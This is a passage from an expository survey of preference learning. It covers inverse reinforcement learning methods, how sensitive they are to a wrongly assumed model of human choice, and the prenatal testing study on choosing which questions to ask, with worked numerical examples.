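But the relaxed test can accept false utilities. Someone with x = y = 0.4 and s = 0.6 would take the job, yet these values pass the test because 0.4 + 0.4 is more than 0.6. If the prior makes the three utilities independent and uniform, 5/6 of the prior probability passes the relaxed test and only 2/3 passes the exact one, so a fifth of the probability the learner keeps is on utilities that could not have produced the choice.

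The bounds are worse when the person takes the job. The exact conclusion is a pair of linear inequalities, s ≥ x and s ≥ y, which excludes two thirds of the prior. The bounds replace the value of the course with 0 and give s ≥ 0, which excludes nothing.

Hansen and colleagues give a longer example with two decisions and three final outcomes. The utility function that gives 1 to the second outcome and 0 to the others satisfies all the relaxed constraints. However, a person with that utility function would expect 0.475 from the first option they took and 0.61 from the one they turned down. The error also shows up on average. Over 30 runs with 200 observations each, FLUF reproduced only about 80% of the cases it had already been given, although the simulated person's preferences never changed. That percentage does not apply to the 2001 method, which picks its utility function differently, but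 the 2001 method searches the same enlarged region.

One remedy is to guess the unseen decisions from the observed ones and treat the guesses as data, so that the constraints need not be relaxed. Hansen and colleagues tried two versions, and both learned faster and more accurately than FLUF in their experiments. However, wrong guesses can contradict each other and leave no utility function that satisfies the constraints, even for a perfectly consistent person. Alternatively, a learner can sample utility functions, solve the whole tree for each one, and discard those that fail to reproduce the observed choices. This gives the exact posterior if the computation is feasible.

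### Inconsistent choices and mistaken beliefs

Discarding every utility function that conflicts with even one observed choice is a drastic rule for learning about people. If a user picks B on Monday and A on Tuesday from the same three plans, only w = 2/3 is consistent with both choices. A continuous prior gives that single point probability zero, so the posterior is undefined. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the person may be indifferent between the options or that their preferences may have changed. The person may also have made a mistake.

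In *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, Nielsen and Jensen (2004) address this problem for influence diagrams, a compact alternative to decision trees. They say that computer scientists had developed several methods for learning a model's probabilities from data but had paid little attention to learning its utilities.

A natural way to repair the Bayesian approach is to allow for mistakes. Suppose that the user picks their best plan 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. After one choice of B and one of A, starting from the uniform prior, there is a 52% chance that A is the user's best plan, a 45% chance that it is B and a 3% chance that it is C. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to long sequences of actions. This requires an additional assumption about how people err, and a wrong assumption will distort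 the inferred preferences.

The observer may also be wrong about what the person believes. Suppose someone pays 20 to insure against a loss of 1,000. If they know that the chance of the loss is 1%, they expect the cover to pay out only 10 on average, so they must dislike risk. If they think the chance is 5%, they expect it to pay out 50 on average and could be indifferent to risk. An observer who assumes that the person knows the true probability will mistake a false belief about it for a dislike of risk.

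*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) drops the assumption that the observer knows the person's beliefs. It models each possible agent as having a utility function, initial beliefs, a discount rate for delay and a noise level, and computes a joint posterior over all four. This avoids false confidence, but it does not by itself separate the two explanations of the insurance purchase, which fit equally well. To separate them, the observer would need another kind of evidence, such as whether the person still buys when the true probability is printed on the policy.

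The 2001 method also requires that the person being observed not use a similar learning method on the observer, because each would then be predicting the other's predictions without end. Hansen and colleagues adopt the same restriction.

### Taste and attitude to risk

Even when an observer knows a person's beliefs, the person's utility for each outcome combines how much they value it with how they feel about risk. This isn't a problem within a fixed tree, because an observer who has learned the utilities of all the outcomes can predict choices among any gambles on them. But if the next problem has new outcomes, it would help to know the two components separately.

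Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate the task from the expert's attitude to risk. They model the expert as maximising the expected value of U(r₁ + r₂ + …), where the rewards describe the task and the increasing function U describes the attitude to risk. If U is a straight line, the expert cares only about the average total reward, as standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes. If U flattens out as the total grows, the expert is averse to risk.

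Their motivating example is a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far and to gamble if they have already earned €1,000. This pattern arises if U is the square root and the gamble is a fair coin toss. With nothing in hand, the safe option has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble an expected utility of about 6.12. With €1,000 in hand, the figures are about 32.40 and 32.77. No policy that depends only on the current state can make both choices, because the person faces the same state with the same two actions each time.

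Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small five-step problem, given different amounts of money already earned. Ten gave answers that depended on the amount. The sample is tiny and unusual, and the choices were hypothetical. The result is still decent evidence against the standard assumption that earlier winnings don't affect choices, although other theories of risk would also predict this effect.

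Risk attitude is hard to learn even when it is separated from taste. Lazzati and Metelli take the rewards as known and try to recover only U. If U(0) = 0, a person with nothing in hand who refuses the gamble shows that U(50) ≥ ½U(150). This is a linear inequality like those of the 2001 method, and many functions satisfy it. The paper proves that two functions that explain the same behaviour can have entirely different optimal policies once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Observing the expert in more environments helps, as it does for rewards. With at least three states, two actions and two steps, an observer who saw all the expert's optimal policies for every possible set of transitions and rewards could determine U completely. Nobody will ever have such data, so the result mainly confirms that the ambiguity comes from a lack of variety in the evidence.

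### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that uncertainty can make preferences easier to infer from decisions. In their main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating someone who is not having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c.

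If a doctor treats a patient at q = 0.3 and sends another home at q = 0.2, then c lies between 0.2 and 0.3. But if the tests are perfect, q is always 0 or 1, so every doctor treats the sick and sends the healthy home, whatever their value of c. We then can't infer c from any number of these decisions.

The number of decisions needed depends on how often the doctor sees borderline patients. To estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

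m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of patients whose probability of a heart attack is close to c. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions give c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline patients are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

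However, these decisions are informative because they force a trade-off, which can exist without uncertainty. The three plans involve no chance, and choosing B still narrows w to less than a third of its range. In the doctor's problem, the right action under certainty is the same for everyone, and uncertainty creates the trade-off. It also creates a different trade-off for each value of q, without anyone having to design them. But the observer has to know q, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people rarely know the true distribution in practice. If the doctor believes that q is 0.4 when it is 0.2, the estimate of c will be wrong in the same way as the inference from the insurance purchase.

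The analysis also covers some doctors who decide badly. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and treat as well as those two readings allow. If the observer knows which readings the doctor uses, the formula above still holds, with q replaced by a redefined probability. If the observer must infer this too, c is still recoverable under an extra smoothness condition, but halving the margin of error can take four times as many decisions rather than twice as many. But if the observer knows only that the doctor's expected cost is within some small amount of the best possible, even unlimited data cannot determine c.

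## Demonstrations from imperfect experts and from many people

An observer who knows only that an expert is nearly optimal cannot work out what the expert wants. The observer also needs some idea of which mistakes the expert tends to make. The most common assumption is that people make cheap mistakes often and expensive ones rarely. In the softmax model, a person choosing among options with utilities U₁, U₂, … picks option i with probability

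P(i) = exp(βUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βUⱼ)

The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

In the three-plan example with β = 1, plans A, B and C are worth 5, 6.5 and 5.5 to a user with w = 0.5, who picks B with probability 0.63, C with 0.23 and A with 0.14. For a user with w = 0.9, B is worth 2.1 points less than A, and the probability of B falls to 0.11. A choice of B is nearly six times as likely from the first user as from the second, but it rules out neither. Starting from a uniform prior on w, one choice of B raises the probability that B is the user's best plan from 29% to 53%. An observer who assumed perfect choices would raise it to 100%. The calculation also still works if a user picks B one day and A the next, which it would not if choices were assumed to be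 perfect.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applies the softmax to every step of a demonstration. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally from then on. The product of these probabilities over the recorded steps is the likelihood of the demonstration under a candidate reward. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

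The prior can encode knowledge about the reward. A prior with a sharp peak at zero fits problems where most states probably have no reward, while a prior with peaks at both ends of the range fits better when a few goal states matter and the rest don't. Ng and Russell's linear program is a special case that returns the most probable reward when the prior has the sharp peak and the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

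Sampling from the posterior takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward has its own Q* and optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves between neighbouring rewards on a grid and keeps track of the current optimal policy. A small change in the reward usually leaves that policy optimal or nearly so, so a few update steps are enough to correct it. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of flawed expert, one that had stopped learning before its policy was optimal and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was substantially closer to the true reward than the estimate from Ng and Russell's method, and the resulting policies had lower loss.

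Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. But this policy can contradict the demonstration. In an invented example, 90% of users have w = 1, 10% have w = 0.5, and a new user picks B. The posterior probability of w = 0.5 is then 60%, and the mean is 0.70, for which A is the best plan. So the learner chooses A for someone who has just chosen B. Choi and Kim raised this kind of objection in 2011, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and they use the most probable reward instead. Here that is w = 0.5, for which B is the best plan. A still has the higher expected value (7.02 against 6.70), so the mean is the right choice if the prior and β are right. If either is in doubt, there is some reason to defer to the user's choice.

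### Choosing whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the softmax to complete paths instead of single actions. Their starting point is Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the expert's feature totals. Many distributions over paths do that, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason that the features supply. Ziebart and colleagues pick the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least beyond the match. When actions have certain results, it has the form

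P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where f is the path's list of feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. (When actions have random results, the paper uses an approximation.)

To fit θ, the learner climbs the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Its gradient is simple:

average feature totals in the demonstrations − expected feature totals under the current θ

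Suppose a user demonstrates plan B, with totals (7, 6), and the learner starts from θ = (0.5, 0.5). The learner's expected totals are (6.26, 5.85), so the gradient is (0.74, 0.15) and both weights rise. Both can rise because θ need not sum to 1, and its overall size serves as β. If the user picks B every time, larger weights always fit better, so they would grow without limit unless something restrained them. Ziebart and colleagues use a fitting method that in effect penalises large weights.

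Softmax over actions and softmax over paths can assign different probabilities to the same routes. For example, three equally good routes might connect two places, with the first two sharing their opening stretch. If drivers choose action by action, half take the third route and a quarter take each of the others. If they choose among whole paths, a third take each route. In the action-by-action model, a route's popularity depends on where the junctions are, and the best route may not be the most probable.

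Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records of trips by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and they described each path with 22 features based on its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403.

| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
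|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Max-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Softmax over actions | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Softmax over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The path model also gave the withheld trips about 2.9 times as much probability as the action model did, on a geometric average.

*Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always choose optimally and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see all their rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this model. The same formula can therefore describe a mistaken detour that an assistant should correct, or a detour the driver takes because they know about roadworks.

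### Learning to outperform the demonstrator

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) restate inverse reinforcement learning as a case of preference elicitation. Both problems involve finding a utility function that explains someone's choices, assuming that people favour options with high expected utility. In inverse reinforcement learning, the options are actions in a changing environment, and the observer usually cannot control which choices the person faces.

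Their model has a prior over reward functions and, for each reward, a prior over policies. The policies are softmax policies with an unknown β, so the learner infers the expert's reliability along with the reward. (Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a given number.) The basic sampler works like this:

1. Draw a reward function and a β from their priors.
2. Compute the softmax policy that follows from them.
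3. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are under that policy.
4. If the record is more probable than under the current candidate, switch to the new one. If it is less probable, switch with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. Then repeat.

In the long run, the sampler visits each candidate in proportion to its posterior probability. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis drew 10,000 samples per problem and averaged the results over 100 randomly generated environments. Some were mazes where a move succeeded 70% of the time, and others were abstract problems where each action led to a different quarter of the states. The demonstrator followed a softmax policy, and the learner followed the best policy for the reward it had inferred.

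The learner consistently outperformed the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. On average, Ng and Russell's linear program, Ramachandran and Amir's method and a game-theoretic method did not improve on the demonstrator. A reviewer objected that the loss measure, which sums the shortfall over all states with equal weight, might favour one method, but a check showed that the basic sampler's policies were strictly better.

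A learner can outperform the only demonstrator it learns from, as the three plans show. A user with w = 0.5 and β = 1 earns 6.06 points on average, because they pick A or C more than a third of the time. A learner that infers w = 0.5 and always picks B earns 6.5. The gain comes entirely from removing the user's mistakes, so it depends on those choices really being mistakes. In these experiments they were, because the simulated demonstrator erred in exactly the way the learner assumed.

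Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do not cover how to choose questions, which is central to most work on elicitation, but a learner could easily add this. Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an extension of the Bayesian method in which the learner asks the expert for demonstrations in the states where the posterior is most uncertain.

### One reward for many people

Ziebart and colleagues learned a single reward for all 25 drivers. A single reward can be badly wrong when people want different things. If half of a service's users have w = 0.1 and half have w = 0.9, all with β = 1, together they choose A 44.5% of the time, B 10.4% and C 45.1%. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can reproduce these shares exactly, with weights of −0.63 on the first objective and −0.55 on the second. These weights imply that the users dislike both objectives, though every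 user likes both. B has the largest combined total but is rarely chosen, and a single reward can fit that only if both weights are negative.

Yang and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they wrote that inverse reinforcement learning works when the hidden preference is fixed. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) addressed it by giving each demonstration its own reward function. The method assumes that the rewards come from an unknown shared distribution, and learns that distribution and the individual rewards together. The demonstrations may come from one person doing several tasks or from several people doing the same task, since the mathematics is identical. Data about earlier people show which rewards are common, so the method needs less evidence from a new person to infer their reward.

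Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also propose a replacement for the softmax, which they call "rather awkward and hard to justify". The observer puts a prior on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal, without saying what form the mistakes take. For a finite set of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the expected error in the estimated values when the calculation uses K sampled policies:

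(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 samples, this bound is about 0.35, for returns that can reach 10. It covers only sampling error, not the ambiguity left by a short demonstration.

Other methods make different assumptions about how people's rewards are related. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) explains that Gleave and Habryka (2018) assume most tasks have rewards close to the average, and penalise each estimate for deviating from it. Clustering methods sort unlabelled demonstrations into groups while learning a reward for each group. Meta-learning methods train on demonstrations from many earlier tasks, so that they can fit a new task's reward from only a few demonstrations.

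All of these methods still need evidence from the new person or task. The hierarchical method needs at least one demonstration for each reward it learns, clustering needs recordings from every group, and meta-learning needs many old demonstrations plus a few new ones. For a user who has given no demonstrations, these methods can infer only what is typical of the population. The 2019 claim is therefore right that the method needs demonstrations, but it overstates how fixed preferences must be, since a preference has to stay fixed only within a demonstration or within a group that the learner treats as one.

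### Routes for Google Maps

The need for demonstrations matters much less when they are plentiful. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports training on 110 million trips over a road network with about 200 million states. The system learns and stores a weight for every stretch of road, then answers each request with an ordinary search for the route with the lowest total weight. It therefore needs no demonstration for a new destination.

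The learned driving routes exactly matched the traveller's own in 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for routes based on travel times with hand-tuned penalties, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which the study tested in fewer cities, the improvement was 24.1%.

The method, receding horizon inverse planning, combines several older ones. It assumes that a traveller weighs all possible paths for the next H steps using a softmax and follows the single best path after that. With H = 1 it becomes the Bayesian action model, and with unlimited H it becomes a version of Ziebart and colleagues' path model. A horizon of 10 gave the best routes and trained 70% faster than the path model. But its advantage in accuracy over the next-best learned policy was only 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and the study used a loose significance threshold of p < 0.122.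 With the richest reward model, the probabilistic methods all matched between 49.9% and 50.3% of driving routes in nine test cities, while max-margin planning, which assumes that travellers follow one best path, matched 46.8%. Allowing for noise therefore helped a good deal in predicting routes, though the exact form of the noise hardly mattered.

The system divides the world map into regions and learns a separate reward for each, which allows preferences to differ between regions. Accuracy drops when it applies one region's reward in another. It uses the same reward for everyone within a region, and the study leaves personalisation to future work.

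The learned reward also includes things that are not preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Travellers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for driving through the gate. This corrects the route, but it doesn't mean that travellers like the gate. The study acknowledges that some of its rewards will not reflect what users really want. This is mostly harmless for a route planner, but it would matter if someone used the same reward to decide where to build a road.

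### Preferences or irrationality

A softmax model can account for occasional slips, but people also err systematically, which makes it hard for an observer to tell errors from preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish them. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, and an observer sees only the resulting policy.

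For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. A user who always picks plan B might be a rational person with w = 0.5. They might also want nothing and pick B by reflex, or have the opposite preferences to the rational person and always choose the option they like least. All three would behave identically in this and every other environment, so the extra environments that resolved other ambiguities in the reward do not help here.

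Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a learner cannot rule out the silly second and third explanations by preferring simple ones. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying an explanation's planner to its reward yields the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. "Picks B by reflex" is the policy with a few lines of code around it, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. Adding two minus signs turns the sensible explanation into the perverse one, so those two are about equally complex. That the sensible explanation is more complex than the reflex is a conjecture, though a well-supported one. The sensible explanation has to include the extent of every human bias, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, disagree about what counts as a bias.

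The argument shows that every method in this field needs an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and that no amount of data can replace it. It does not show that such assumptions are hard to find. The softmax with a positive β already excludes both the reflex and the perverse user, though it is wrong about people in other ways. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge one another's wants and failings all the time, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The theorem also applies to more than demonstrations, because answering a question is an action too, and a planner that always gives wrong answers fits the replies as well as an honest one.

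One response is to include the biases in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* does this for temptation, as well as for the false beliefs described earlier. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 now. But $110 in 31 days, worth about $3.44 now, beats $100 in 30 days, worth about $3.23. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. The model allows for both naive people, who don't foresee this change, and sophisticated people, who do and may take a longer route to avoid walking past a doughnut shop.

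In one example, a person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a softmax model, the person prefers doughnuts and the café visit is noise. The model with temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because one of the doughnut visits began as a walk towards it. When the researchers showed 120 people similar routes, they rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations. This agreement supports the assumption, though a probability of 0.59 is far from certain. The method also requires someone to think of each bias in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tries to learn the planner from data instead. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the approach starts from a planner that is rational apart from noise and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.

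### When the model of choice is wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how fast the resulting errors grow. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate studied which departures from an assumed model a learner can tolerate. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how much such departures distort the inferred reward. Their measure of the distance between two rewards ranges from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

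If the learner assumes a discount factor that differs at all from the expert's, or transition probabilities that are slightly wrong, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards. The cause is the shaping ambiguity, because shaping terms cancel along a path only for one discount factor. Suppose that the robot from the earlier example has γ = 0.9 and the learner assumes it is 0.91. The learner might add a shaping term with Φ = 5,000 at the halfway point, which changes nothing under its own assumption. At the robot's true discount factor, though, every arrival at the halfway point leaves an extra reward of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, when reaching the depot is worth only 10.

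Small errors in the observed behaviour can do as much harm. The expert with two exits in the earlier example gets a reward of 0.31 at every later step on the right and 0.30 on the left. With γ = 0.9 the discounted difference adds up to 0.09, so at β = 1 this expert goes right 52% of the time. An expert with the two rewards swapped goes right 48% of the time. The two experts behave almost identically despite their opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous model of choice has this weakness, including the softmax and maximum-entropy models.

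These are worst cases, and some are less serious in practice. The distance ignores how much a person cares, so it counts confusing 0.31 with 0.30 as a total failure, although the mistake barely affects that expert. Few learners with a prior favouring small rewards would choose a shaping term of 5,000. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may make their results less severe, provided that the true reward is still among them. A designer who fixes a short list of objectives and leaves only the weights unknown imposes such a restriction, and so risks excluding the true reward.

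Restricting preference weights to sum to 1 can also introduce an error when the learner assumes the wrong β. Skalse and Abate report that a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but weights with a fixed sum cannot be rescaled. If a user has w = 0.9 and β = 1, a learner that assumes β = 2 will converge to a weight of about 0.78, however many choices it observes, and one that assumes β = 0.5 will converge to 1. Both would still pick plan A, but they would give this user different plans in any problem where the best plan changes at 0.85. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully before relying on them, and suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of data.

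## Choosing which questions to ask: the prenatal testing study

A system can also learn about a person's preferences by asking them. Unlike a system that only observes, it can then choose the question it would learn most from. In 2000, Chajewska and colleagues showed how a system could choose its questions when advising pregnant women about tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome.

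### A decision with 108 outcomes

The woman first chooses between amniocentesis, chorionic villus sampling (CVS) and no test. Later, knowing the result if there is one, she decides whether to end the pregnancy. CVS is more accurate than amniocentesis and doctors can do it earlier, but it carries a higher risk of miscarriage. A miscarriage or a termination may also make a later pregnancy less likely. The system has all these probabilities, along with the risk of an abnormality, which rises with the mother's age.

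An outcome combines five facts: which test the woman had (three possibilities), whether the fetus has the condition (two), whether the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage, a termination or neither (three), what she knew about the fetus (three), and whether she has a successful pregnancy later (two). That makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 outcomes, though some of them are impossible or very unlikely. A strategy, which is this literature's word for a policy, determines the probability of each outcome, so its expected utility is

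EU(s) = Σ P(o|s) u(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. The system knows the probabilities and lacks the utilities. The problem therefore has the same form as the three plans, with up to 108 unknowns instead of one.

Doctors had often used a single utility function for everybody, which led to the advice that all women over 35 should have a test. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best strategy depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

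### The standard gamble

The usual way to measure a utility is the standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. It needs a best and a worst outcome as anchors. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) assigned utility 1 to a healthy baby after a healthy pregnancy in which the mother knew throughout that the baby was unaffected, and utility 0 to the mother's death.

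The interviewer offers a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. If a woman has no preference between the two at p = 0.9, the certain outcome has utility 0.9 for her, because that is the gamble's expected utility when the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. In a typical medical version, the gamble is a pill that cures a condition with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death.

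Finding the exact p takes a series of questions for every outcome. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013; first published in 2000) reports that interviewers in this field covered about ten outcomes an hour. Even without the least likely outcomes, 66 remain, so a full interview would take more than six hours.

Each question in the 2000 method is about one outcome at one value of p, and the answer shows whether the outcome's utility lies above or below that value. The method does not search for the exact p, so the next question may be about a different outcome.

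### A prior from other women

Before the first question, the system has information only about what women in general tend to want. Chajewska and Koller derive this from interviews that Miriam Kuppermann's team conducted in San Francisco. Of 70 women, 51 completed the interview, which covered 22 outcomes. The model assumes that the population contains a few types of people and that utilities within each type follow a bell curve in many dimensions. The women are not labeled by type, so the learning algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each woman is to belong to each type and re-estimating the types' averages and spreads.

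The best models had three types and linked how a woman felt about losing the pregnancy to how she felt about Down's syndrome and future pregnancies. Chajewska and Koller find these links intuitive, but say the database is too small to establish the true structure. A prior like this can also flag an unusual set of answers, so the interviewer can check whether the woman has rare preferences or is just tired.

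The 1998 paper used the same interviews in a simpler way. It grouped women by the strategy that suited them, so two women with quite different utilities could share a group if the same advice was good for both. Only four of the 18 sensible strategies were best for any of the 55 women it included. A short decision tree then assigned each new woman to a group, using at most six questions for a teenager and five for a 45-year-old. The first question for a teenager was how bad it would be to have no test and then a child with Down's syndrome. The risk at that age is so low that only extreme answers change the advice. At 45, the answers about abortion and miscarriage mattered more. These trees are easy for a doctor to read, but they don't show how much a particular woman might lose by following the advice.

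### The loop

Chajewska and colleagues interleave the advice with the questions. Starting from the prior, the system does the following.

1. It computes the best strategy for the mean utilities. (The means are enough, as the mean of w was.)
2. It estimates the expected loss from stopping now. It samples many utility functions from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how far the current recommendation falls short.
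3. If the expected loss is below a chosen threshold, it stops and recommends the strategy.
4. Otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution with the answer, and goes back to step 1.

The value of information of a question is the expected gain in decision quality from its answer:

P(yes) × (best expected utility after yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after no) − (best expected utility now)

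In the three-plan example with a uniform prior on w, the system initially recommends B, which has an expected value of 6.5 and an expected loss of 1.06. The best single question is whether w exceeds 9/17, the point where A and C tie. A yes, which has probability 8/17, raises the mean of w to 13/17, and the system switches to A, with an expected value of 7.65. A no lowers the mean to 9/34, and the system switches to C, with an expected value of 7.15. The average over both answers is 7.38, so asking the question raises the expected value by 15/17, or about 0.88. The question is equivalent to "Would you rather have A or C?", which doesn't mention B, the plan the system would have recommended without asking.

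The expected loss is now 0.18 whichever answer the user gave, so with a threshold of 0.2 the system would stop. On average, users are better off than if they had not answered, but the 29% whose best plan is B are worse off. For example, a user with w = 0.55 who answers honestly gets A, worth 5.5 to them, but would have got B, worth 6.55, by not answering. With a threshold of 0.1 the system would go on to ask about A and B after a yes, or B and C after a no, and every user would end up with their best plan.

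Plans A and C are the best pair to ask about and also the best pair to show a user who can pick one. That pair is worth 7.38 on average, compared with 7.06 for B and C and 7 for A and B. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, under very general conditions, the best options to recommend are also the best options to ask about.

### Why the best question lies at a tie

A standard gamble can use any p between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions about each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the system needs to consider only the values of p at which two strategies tie.

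If the utility of one outcome varies while the others stay at their means, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line in that utility, just as each plan's value is a straight line in w. If the system asks whether w exceeds 3/8, where B and C tie, it would choose C after a no. After a yes, the mean of w is 11/16, and it would choose A. Users with w between 3/8 and 9/17 therefore get A, although C would suit them better. If the system moves the split to 9/17, those users get C and nobody else's plan changes. The value of the question rises from 0.68 to 0.88.

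The same repair works whenever the two strategies that would follow the answers do not tie at the split. After the move, some other strategy may be better for one of the new ranges, which can only increase the value of the question. So the best split at a tie is at least as good as any other split. If m strategies are each best for some value of the utility, the system has to check at most 2m − 1 splits, and m is never larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree.

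This argument assumes that learning one utility reveals nothing about the others. When utilities are linked, Chajewska and colleagues choose questions using a bell-curve approximation of the distribution, but use the exact distribution to decide when to stop asking.

### What the simulated interviews found

Chajewska and colleagues divided the 51 women's utility functions into five groups. They learned the prior from four groups and simulated interviews with the fifth, taking the answers from the recorded utilities, and repeated this with each group as the test. They ran this five-fold cross-validation separately for each maternal age, and the ranges below cover the results across ages.

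| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The method needed only a handful of yes-or-no questions in place of a six-hour interview. It also needed fewer questions than the 1998 trees to reach about the same loss. It tended to overestimate the remaining loss, so it erred towards asking too many questions.

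On a scale from the mother's death to the best outcome, a loss of 0.01 is as bad as moving one percentage point of probability from the best outcome to death. Most people would not call that negligible, and a loss of 0.28 is very serious. The stopping rule controls the expected loss, which is an average over everyone who might have given the same answers, so it cannot protect a woman whose utilities are unusual. The tighter threshold is therefore probably more sensible here, even though it requires two or three times as many questions.

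These numbers also rest on little data. Each prior came from about 41 women. The sample was too small to learn how the utilities of different outcomes are correlated, so the experiments used a single Gaussian that treated them as independent. Chajewska and colleagues also assumed that utilities do not vary with age, and used all 51 women to represent every age. The interviews covered only 22 outcomes, so most of the 108 utilities in the simulated interviews presumably did not come directly from a woman's answers.

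### Planning several questions ahead

The loop calculates the value of each question as if it were the last. Boutilier constructed a case where this fails badly. Six outcomes are arranged in a circle, and a seventh is a safe alternative. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes on the circle (utility about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05), and each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the user loves. The safe outcome has a utility of about 0.75. For each pair, one decision yields either outcome with equal probability, and a seventh decision guarantees the safe outcome.

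At the start, the safe decision is best, because a guess at the pair is worth only 0.35. If the system asks whether the user loves outcome 1, a yes leaves two possible pairs. Guessing one of them is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, less than the safe decision's 0.75. A no leaves four pairs, so a guess is worth even less. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has a value of zero on its own. But two or three questions always identify the pair and raise the user's utility to 0.95. Even after subtracting Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, about 0.90 remains if the answers are reliable.

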